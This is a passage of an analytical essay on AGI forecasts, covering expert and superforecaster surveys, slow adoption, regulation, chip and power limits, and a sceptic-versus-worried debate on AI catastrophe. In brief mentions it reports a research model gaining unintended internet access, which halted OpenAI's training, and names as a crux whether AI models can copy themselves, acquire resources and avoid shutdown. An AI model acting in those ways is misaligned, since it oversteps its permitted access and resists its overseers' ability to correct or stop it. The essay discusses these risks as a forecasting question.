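Every group considered rapid progress the least likely of the three scenarios. Economists gave it 14% on average and superforecasters 12.6%. Karger and colleagues mostly combine the industry and policy professionals into one group of "AI experts". These experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their probabilities for slow progress running from 16.5% to 60%. Such differences within a group were much larger than the differences between groups.

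Assuming rapid AI progress, the AI experts expected the US economy to be growing by 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, while economists expected 3.5%. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it will exist.

This survey has its own selection problem. The organisers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished. The survey took eight hours on average, and people willing to spend that long may be unusually careful forecasters or unusually sceptical of quick answers.

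Together the two surveys suggest that a job in the AI industry does not by itself produce the leaders' short timelines, but they provide very little evidence about the leaders themselves. The few people who run the top AI companies differ from their staff in several ways. They founded or rose to the top of these companies partly because of what they believed, they own much larger shares, they speak for the companies in public, and they see results from every team. Any of these differences could explain why their dates are earlier. If the explanation is that they see more results, that would be a reason to believe them, but there are too few leaders for a survey to separate the possible explanations.

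### Weighing a biased but informed source

A forecaster can update on a company's statement as she would on any other evidence, by multiplying her odds that the claim is true by the statement's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and in September 2026 it wrote that it was making "strong progress" towards this goal. Suppose a forecaster had previously given the goal a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks OpenAI would be 90% likely to claim strong progress if it were going to succeed, and still 60% likely if it were going to fail, because it has investors to reassure and its researchers may be sincerely overconfident. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. Multiplying her odds by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 4, so her probability rises from 20% to 27%.

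If an equally well-informed source with nothing to gain had said the same thing, she might put the chance of hearing it before a failure at only 10%. The ratio would then be 9, and her probability would rise to 69%. OpenAI's bias removes most but not all of the statement's value. She would be right to ignore it completely only if OpenAI were just as likely to make it before a failure as before a success.

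The ratio depends on how much the company risks by being wrong. It risks almost nothing by making a vague remark in an interview. A measured figure in a securities filing is riskier to invent, so it deserves a higher ratio, provided that it measures something relevant to AGI. When a second company makes the same claim, the forecaster should not simply multiply by 1.5 again, because both companies' leaders went through the same selection and face the same incentives.

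Bad news from a biased source is much more informative than good news. In this example, OpenAI has a 10% chance of admitting to serious delays if it is going to succeed and a 40% chance if it is going to fail. An admission would therefore have a likelihood ratio of one quarter, and the forecaster's probability that OpenAI will succeed would fall from 20% to about 6%.

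## Slow adoption, regulation and physical limits

A forecaster can believe most of what AI companies say about their models and still expect AGI to arrive late, because important inventions usually take a long time to spread. But a delay affects a forecast only if it postpones the event being forecast. Companies may take longer than expected to build a system with the required abilities. Governments, or the companies themselves, may hold back its training or release. Customers may take years to put it to use. Karger and colleagues point out that debates about AI and the economy often conflate what AI will be able to do with how quickly it will spread.

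Suppose a company finishes a system in 2032 that does every job, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. Regulators let the company sell it in 2034, and half of all firms use it by 2045. HLMI arrives in 2032, because its definition in the researcher surveys requires feasibility, not adoption. LEAP's AGI arrives in 2034 at the earliest, because its definition requires a commercial product. World economic growth above 15% a year, if it ever happens, probably doesn't start until the 2040s.

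| Event | Slow building | No permission to train | No permission to release | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Postpones it | Postpones it | No effect | No effect |
| XPT "advanced AI" | Postpones it | Postpones it | Little effect, if the public knows of the system | No effect |
| LEAP's AGI | Postpones it | Postpones it | Postpones it | Little effect |
| Growth above 15% | Postpones it | Postpones it | Postpones it | Postpones it |

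Slow adoption can also slow AI development indirectly, because companies with few paying customers have less money to build the next model. That has not been a problem so far, since AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. A chip shortage can stop a company from training a model, or make a finished model too expensive to meet the cost limits in the definitions of HLMI and LEAP's AGI.

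### Factories and computers

The best-known example of slow adoption is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

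A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. This usually required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still worked.

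Computers also took a long time to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains came in the late 1990s, when information technology arguably added 0.65 percentage points a year to the growth of US total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expect AI to add roughly half that much by 2030 and about that much by 2050.

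Slow and uneven adoption was the most common reason those economists gave for expecting powerful AI to have a small effect. Many cited electricity, cars and personal computers to explain their modest growth forecasts. One added that companies first spend money on retraining and new ways of working, which the national accounts don't count as an asset, so productivity looks poor before it improves.

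This history is good evidence about what happens after an invention works, but much weaker evidence about when it will work. The forty-year wait for the productivity surge began when Edison's power station opened, so knowing the length of that wait would not have helped anyone in 1870 forecast the opening. A forecaster who adds decades for adoption when asked about HLMI is likewise predicting when it will be widely used rather than when it will exist.

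### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in general in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish several stages: the invention of new methods, such as large language models; the development of products; the decision to use a product; and its spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect transformative economic effects to take decades.

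Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They say they are stating a worldview without answering every objection. Their view covers the development of AI as well as its adoption, since they reject scenarios in which AI suddenly becomes vastly more capable. But the future they describe includes AI far more advanced than the models of 2025, still under human control.

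By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were putting even more weight on what happens after an AI system exists. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. For example, AI may well find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years. They criticise people who stop at that observation, and they ask how regulators and researchers could make testing faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

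Someone could accept nearly all of this view and still expect HLMI in the 2030s. It is mainly a reason to doubt explosive economic growth, which is also what the XPT's superforecasters were most sceptical about.

### AI that speeds up its own development

The main reply to the slow-adoption argument is that AI companies can use their own technology before anyone else. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, protect patients' records and retrain its staff, while an AI company can give a new model to its researchers the day training ends. This is one reason AI came to write nearly all of Anthropic's code while most other businesses were far behind.

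If AI can do AI research, each model could help to build a better one, which is called *recursive self-improvement*. AGI might then arrive while most office workers were still learning to use earlier models. Some experts expect recursive self-improvement to cause an explosion of capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a wave of LEAP questions about it.

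The work that AI can't do limits how much it can speed up research. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that took 100 days would then take 28 (8 + 20), making research about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so research could never become more than five times faster. That limit would disappear if AI could also do the remaining work.

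Kapoor and colleagues expect the remaining part to be difficult. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. OpenAI's figures fit this distinction, since its agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at complex coding.

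These tests show what agents could do in 2026, and the LEAP medians leave about twenty years for improvement. The sceptics don't rule out such improvement either. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) looks for agreement with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research. The shared proposals include preventing unmonitored self-improvement. The disagreement relevant to an AGI forecast is about how soon AI can do open-ended research, and the history of factories is little guide to that.

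### Slow adoption in the forecasts

In LEAP, superforecasters expected slower adoption of driverless cars than experts did, with a median forecast for the cars' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 that was less than half the experts'. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, so the forecast depends largely on how quickly companies can build fleets and get permission to run them in more cities. Kapoor and colleagues say the public resists self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

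Superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to earn nearly twice the share of new-drug revenue in 2040 that experts expected. This seems to be evidence against the idea that superforecasters apply a general rule of slow change, because new drugs must go through years of trials and such a rule should have led to a low figure.

The wording may be part of the explanation. Murphy and colleagues asked about drugs "discovered using AI methods available after 2022", and a drug company can start using such methods in its laboratories without approval from the public or a regulator. A drug discovered in the late 2020s could also finish its trials by 2040. The superforecasters may therefore have judged each case separately. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them expecting more than half of the revenue to come from AI-discovered drugs and another quarter expecting less than 10%.

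Karger and colleagues ran a cleaner test by asking forecasters to assume the same scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and comparing what they expected AI to do. Under that scenario, superforecasters expected generative AI to assist with 33% of US work hours in 2050, while AI experts expected 60% and economists 62%.

The 33% could be low partly because superforecasters expected AI to replace some workers completely, and not only because they expected slow adoption. If AI replaces an accountant completely, her working hours drop out of the statistic. In the same scenario, superforecasters expected white-collar jobs to fall to 16% of the labour force by 2050, lower than the AI experts' 18% and the economists' 20%. They also expected the economy to grow by 4% a year in the late 2040s, faster than the economists' forecast and slower than the AI experts'.

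Superforecasters' written explanations are better evidence that they expect the future to resemble the past. They were the only group to rely on historical trends more than on anything else for both economic growth and total factor productivity. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey displayed the historical figures prominently, which may have pulled everyone's forecasts towards those figures.

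Survey respondents were told that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it. Superforecasters still considered rapid progress unlikely, so expecting slow adoption can't be their only reason. When LEAP repeated the question in February 2026, superforecasters gave rapid progress a median probability of 15%, as did the panel's computer scientists. Its AI industry and policy professionals gave 23%.

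In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panelists directly what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that survey wave includes the forecast dates but not the answers to this question, so the explanations in the economic survey remain the better guide to forecasters' reasons.

### Disagreement about effects or about AI

Economists disagree widely about AI's effect on growth, which may be because they expect AI to progress at different speeds or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each economist's growth forecasts and divided the variation into parts. For growth in the years leading up to 2030, about 84% of the variation came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth at a given pace of AI progress, and 0.3% from disagreement about whether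 progress would be rapid. Among superforecasters, disagreement about growth at a given pace accounted for 10.8% of the variation, and disagreement about whether progress would be rapid accounted for 0.5%.

A rough calculation shows why the 0.3% is so small. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a probability between 6.7% and 20%. The median growth forecast was 3.3% a year with rapid progress and between 2% and 2.6% without it. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% therefore adds only about 0.13 percentage points to expected growth. By contrast, when the economists all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

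The method understates disagreement about AI because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios. The economists differed most about the probability of slow progress, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 17% to 60%, but the calculation treats the resulting differences in growth forecasts as disagreement about economic effects. Moving 43 percentage points of probability, the width of that range, from slow to moderate progress adds about 0.26 percentage points to expected growth. That is larger than the effect of disagreement about rapid progress, but small compared with the full spread of forecasts.

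The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, writing that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He may be right about a different group, since Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may leave out people in the industry who expect the fastest progress. Economists could disagree with one another mainly about AI's economic effects, and with company leaders mainly about AI itself.

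The result concerns economic growth, not the date of AGI. It helps explain why a forecaster might give 15% growth a very low probability even if capable AI arrives soon. But it can't explain why the XPT's superforecasters gave 2060 as the date for "advanced AI", because that milestone required a system to pass four tests and didn't depend on anyone adopting it.

### Laws and pauses in 2026

Regulation could postpone AGI under every definition if it stopped companies from training more capable models. The main state laws of this period, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, instead require transparency, so that governments can see what AI companies are doing before anyone writes stricter rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* reports that Amodei supports this approach. Transformer called it "dangerously naive" for someone who thinks powerful AI is one or two years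 away.

Congress had passed no comparable federal law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, including Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That could postpone LEAP's AGI but not HLMI. A discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. That could postpone both milestones, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it early in 2027, those measures would take effect in the second half of 2028, around the time Demis Hassabis expects AGI.

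Governments can act faster by issuing orders. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Such an order can take a finished system off the market, but the system and the knowledge of how to build it remain. By November Anthropic was offering a successor, Fable 5.2, to the general public.

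Restrictions on chips affect an earlier stage, the building of models. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources at the Chinese company Moonshot who expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power completely. That delay would not postpone AGI if an American company was going to build it first.

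AI companies have also paused their own work. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continued.

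The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A small effect is plausible because other companies are still training models and Anthropic's own researchers are still working. If similar pauses each had the same effect, it would take at least 120 of them to postpone those capabilities by a year.

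Pauses in releasing models may matter more for LEAP's question. Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If a company does this, it could have AGI for years without meeting LEAP's requirement of a commercial product.

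On this evidence, regulation and voluntary pauses have affected who could use certain models, and when, much more than they have slowed the leading companies' research. Stricter limits are still possible, particularly after a serious accident, and a forecaster with a median in the late 2040s has to allow for two decades in which governments could impose them. The companies' leaders expect AGI within about three years, which leaves much less time for new laws to delay it.

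### Chips and electricity

Physical limits could slow AI development regardless of what governments decide. Companies need chips to train and run models, and electricity to power the chips. Some economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected these needs to hold AI back, and one wrote, "Power plants and robots need to be built first."

Growth in new AI computing power has already slowed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. Growth was likely to slow somewhat anyway because the industry started from a small base, so physical shortages may not be the only cause.

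A change of that size can move a forecast by years. Suppose AGI needs a thousand times as much computing power as today's largest training runs, and that training runs grow at the same rate as chip sales. Companies would get there in about four years at sixfold annual growth, seven and a half years at 2.5-fold growth, and seventeen years at 1.5-fold growth. Better methods would shorten all three periods by reducing the computing power that a given ability requires.

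Electricity supplies grow much more slowly than chip sales. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 by 2030, an increase of about 16% a year. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than the local grids can supply, so companies won't build all of them.

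Newer chips do more computing with each unit of electricity, so computing power can grow much faster than electricity use. But companies can't count on efficiency to make up the whole difference indefinitely. Forecasters therefore have good reasons to expect growth to slow further before 2030.

Forecasters don't seem to regard electricity as a hard limit. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study expected AI's share of US electricity use to rise from about 1% to 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, superforecasters expect a share of 19.5% in 2050, the same as AI experts and more than the 15% economists expect.

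These limits alone cannot easily explain a date as late as 2047 either. If the computing power of the largest training runs grew by only 1.5-fold a year, it would still be more than 3,000 times greater after twenty years. A forecaster who gives 2047 because of shortages must think either that growth will nearly stop or that AGI needs thousands of times more computing power than companies use today. The second belief depends on how AI systems learn, so forecasters cannot check it using figures for chip sales or power supply.

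## Whether generalists know too little about machine learning

People could become superforecasters without understanding *machine learning*, the methods by which AI systems learn from data. Critics of the XPT therefore attributed its late dates to the superforecasters knowing too little about the field to see how quickly it was moving.

Some generalists admitted to gaps in their knowledge. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) quotes one who had to forecast the price of computing power: "I'm operating completely outside of my area of expertise here". Peter McCluskey, who took part in the XPT, found that many superforecasters saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He had the most success persuading someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed to the computer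 scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject, that person came to think the problem might be solvable.

But generalists' lack of knowledge explains their late forecasts only if learning more about machine learning would lead them to forecast earlier dates. Ignorance can also make people expect advances too soon. In the 2017 comparison of opinions about automation, non-experts gave dates several decades earlier than AI experts did.

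### What a forecaster could be missing

People can know about machine learning in several ways, and plenty of people have one kind of knowledge without the others. An engineer knows how to build a model and which changes tend to improve it. Someone who follows the field's results knows what the latest models can do and how fast benchmark scores have risen. Someone who reads the debates about AI knows the arguments about where it is heading, such as the case for recursive self-improvement.

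Recent results probably matter most for forecasting next year's score on a mathematics test, because they show current scores and how fast they are improving. Engineering knowledge helps a forecaster spot improvements that nobody has tried yet. Forecasting whether AGI will arrive by 2050 is harder, because test scores don't show how much remains to be done. The forecaster has to weigh arguments about whether today's methods can lead to AGI at all.

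Engineers disagree about those arguments, even though engineering knowledge ought to help in judging them. In a 2022 survey, published AI researchers gave a median year of 2060 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so detailed knowledge of how models work did not by itself lead people to predict early dates.

In "The Extinction Tournament" (2023), which Rosenberg and colleagues quote, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before". He doubted that even a smart person could absorb the topic in a couple of months of discussion alongside many other questions. He suspected that some of the tournament's AI experts were also unfamiliar with the arguments, since they might be "people who make robot arms or something". McCluskey hadn't noticed any participants with substantial expertise in machine learning.

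If they were right, the XPT was a poor test of what knowledgeable people believe, but that would not show that the superforecasters' dates were too late. Alexander was also writing about extinction, and someone can think that AGI will arrive in 2040 without ever having considered whether it would be dangerous.

The usual reply is that research and forecasting are different skills. A researcher who knows how to improve one kind of model has no special practice at estimating the probability of what a whole field will achieve, and rarely finds out how good her guesses were. Some readers of the XPT results also suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their worldview and too little with thoughtful sceptics.

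### Predicting test scores

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest that allows a rough comparison. In August 2021 his group asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would achieve on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The 60 to 70 participants were professional generalists, though Hypermind rather than Good Judgment had recruited them.

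MATH consists of mathematics contest problems that require a written answer, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. The other two tests measured how well AI recognises actions in videos and how well it classifies images altered to fool it.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
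| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range the forecasters considered 90% likely. The forecasters had expected the MATH score to rise about six percentage points from 6.9%, but it rose 43.

Some of that miss was bad luck, because the MATH result for a model called Minerva came out on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the same forecasts would have been slightly too optimistic. Still, the forecasters should have assigned more probability to a jump. On an older language test, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, and a forecaster who knew that history could have used it as a reference class.

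Machine-learning researchers would probably have done no better than the Hypermind forecasters. In 2021, Steinhardt thought their forecasts were too bold, especially the prediction that AI would score 52% on MATH by 2025, which he called "wild". He believed the typical researcher expected even slower progress than he did. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. No researchers had written down numerical forecasts, so his account of what they expected is only an impression.

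He also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety to predict the MATH score for 2026. In June 2022, AI reached a score at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

In July 2022 Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts for the following June, and this time he did well. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. A result at the 50th percentile would have matched his median exactly. The MATH result fell within the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave, but their median for MMLU was 72.5%, and the result was again far outside their range.

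His engineering knowledge clearly helped with MMLU. He had worked out that a model combining the strengths of two existing ones would score about 74.2%, so the Hypermind forecasters were predicting a lower score for the following summer than researchers could already expect from published methods. On MATH, he foresaw most of the changes that would raise the score, but forgot that newer models would also learn from more data.

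The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day were slightly better than Steinhardt's. Most Metaculus users are presumably not machine-learning researchers, so close attention to recent results may have been enough. Steinhardt's own record also suggests this, since he was already a machine-learning researcher in 2021. By 2022 he had seen a year of surprising results, and he made careful forecasts instead of relying on his impressions. He concluded that experts can forecast well if they have a little training and a reason to be accurate.

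Two tests in one year are a small sample, and the contest paid little, about $20 per person for each question. One participant in the Hypermind contest stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's results for months before the public did, and that knowledge helps more on such a question than years of study.

The XPT shows a similar weakness. Its superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than its experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions (Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

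Forecasters can avoid errors as large as those of 2021. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a later survey in which the median forecast for a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and AI scored 40.7%. The respondents were a little too optimistic about software problems (a forecast of 88% against a score of 80.9%) and much too pessimistic about cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%).

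### Eight weeks of argument

Forecasting a test score a year ahead takes little theory. The best evidence on whether generalists failed to understand the theory comes from an *adversarial collaboration* in April and May 2023, a kind of study in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so the study bears on AGI dates only indirectly.

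Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All eleven sceptics had taken part in the XPT, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and stood out for their reasoning or willingness to cooperate.

The worried group included AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Several also had strong forecasting records, so comparing the two groups does not cleanly separate forecasting skill from knowledge of AI.

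The organisers tried to fix the problems Alexander and others had complained about. The sceptics, who had been accused of knowing too little, read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century in history. Most attended three one-hour sessions where they could question AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried expert.

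At the end, everyone listed the best arguments for both sides, and the two groups' lists were largely the same. Both groups wrote that the sceptics doubted theoretical arguments without real examples and thought that killing every human would be very hard. Both groups also wrote that the worried group saw rapid progress, commercial pressure to be careless, and a difficult technical problem in giving AI the right goals.

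A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the worried group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The worried group's list did not include the sceptics' point that 2100 is too soon for such dangerous AI. But at least one member of the group had understood part of that point and named the delay in bringing AI into the economy as the sceptics' most helpful argument.

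After this much discussion, it is hard to believe that the sceptics had never encountered the case for worrying about AI. Some participants still felt misunderstood, though, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength.

Their forecasts hardly changed:

| Question | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
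| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economic growth above 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates of the risk of a catastrophe and none raised theirs. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like learning from the debate: a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Three said they hadn't expected governments and the public to react as strongly as they did to GPT-4, which came out just before the project began. Five of the sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

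The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already been through four months of the XPT without changing their minds. Other superforecasters might have been easier to persuade. Even so, if unfamiliarity with the arguments had been the main cause of the disagreement, 80 hours should have had more effect.

### Agreement about 2100

The most interesting result for AGI forecasts is that both groups considered powerful AI very likely this century. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, so the sceptics evidently did not rule out machines matching the human mind.

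The two groups may still have disagreed by decades about when powerful AI would arrive, since a forecaster who gives a 90% chance by 2100 could have a median of 2040 or 2080. The worried group must have expected it fairly soon, because they expected AI to be the main force in the world by 2045, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The sceptics gave a late date for this, and three of the eleven thought it would never happen. Their date is weaker evidence of when they expected powerful AI, because they expected a long interval between its arrival and its becoming the main force in the world.

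The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long interval in their explanations and follow-up interviews. They thought AI might do 95% of cognitive tasks and still leave many important ones to people, as had happened with self-driving cars. Robots might take much longer to develop than reasoning, and AI without them would struggle to control physical resources. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the worried group.

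A shortage of capable robots would not delay AGI as LEAP defines it. Leftover cognitive tasks could, and so could a very high cost.

The sceptics' beliefs about machine learning also gave them reasons to expect AI itself to develop slowly. Some thought developers would need new conceptual breakthroughs because language models were only matching patterns. Others expected AI companies to run out of useful training data. Two said in interviews that they would change their views if AI could learn from sensory data as people do, because they expected limited gains from training on text.

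The worried experts disagreed about the breakthroughs. One thought that researchers could reach AI far beyond human level by cleverly combining existing methods, if computing power kept growing. Several expected human-level AI to speed up research on its successors. A forecaster who knew machine learning well could better follow this disagreement, but no experiment could settle it in 2023, and the two sceptics with domain expertise remained sceptical.

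### Slow change and long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining disagreement to beliefs that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the history of species, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others, including large mammals on most continents. Knowing more about machine learning would not show anyone which starting point is the better guide.

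The assumption that change is slow probably affects AGI dates as well as estimates of risk. Superforecasters relied on historical trends in the later economic survey, which suggests the same habit. A person with this habit will tend to expect any unprecedented event to come late, however much she knows about the technology.

The groups also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps. If an argument has five steps, each with an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. One sceptic listed the steps to extinction in this way, beginning with developers creating superintelligent AI and that AI having harmful goals.

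The worried group could use the same arithmetic in reverse. If humanity needs five safeguards to hold, and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all five hold is also only 33%. Similarly, one forecaster can list everything that researchers must achieve for AGI to arrive by 2040, while another lists every approach that must fail for it not to arrive. Their choice of list then determines much of their forecast before they consider any facts about AI.

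Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about what this difference meant. One suggested that the worried group needed a longer argument because they were predicting a break with history and had to explain why the future would be different, whereas the sceptics could point out that nothing like this had ever happened.

Another reader accepted this explanation but thought it didn't help the worried group's case. The reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that this one had failed to persuade a group of intelligent people with good forecasting records. The reader added that people who work on AI safety have a stake in the conclusion, since their work is among the most important in history if they are right, while the superforecasters would have lost little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%.

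That is a fair reason to doubt the estimates of catastrophe. It is a weaker reason to doubt early AGI dates, which can be based on measured trends in what AI can do as well as on theory. It also depends on skill in forecasting elections and wars carrying over to judging theories about AI. The institute's questions for future research include whether people who trust theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts.

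### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. They forecast the most promising ones. The best crux for bringing the two sides' estimates closer was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median worried expert gave it 25%.

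Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much closer each possible pair of opponents would be once they knew the answer. The pair with the middle result, Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a worried expert (both pseudonyms), began 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of a catastrophe.

| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
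| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the event a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. The expected gap between them once the outcome is known is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or a little under 22 points. The best crux anyone could find would remove only about one point of the disagreement, or roughly 5%. Nearly all of that convergence would come from Yael becoming less worried if the event didn't happen.

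Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. If METR did find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations would move them. Forecasters like this do not need to be taught more theory, and will update when the results arrive.

Many of the questions about AI's abilities turned out to be weak cruxes. Learning whether AI could solve new mathematical problems, for example, would have left the middle pair slightly further apart. The two sides expected different things to follow from the same abilities, so better knowledge of machine learning would not necessarily have helped them agree.

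The sceptics also did not want to defer to specialists. The researchers asked what would happen if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates of a catastrophe. The worried group would have become much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their estimates at all. Their estimates had little room to fall, but one sceptic also explained that the safety researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

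### Software tasks and virology

By spring 2026 superforecasters showed no sign of lagging behind experts on current results. Their median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' and nine years earlier than the public's. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a task AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. Superforecasters said 3.5 hours, experts 3.4 and the public 3.

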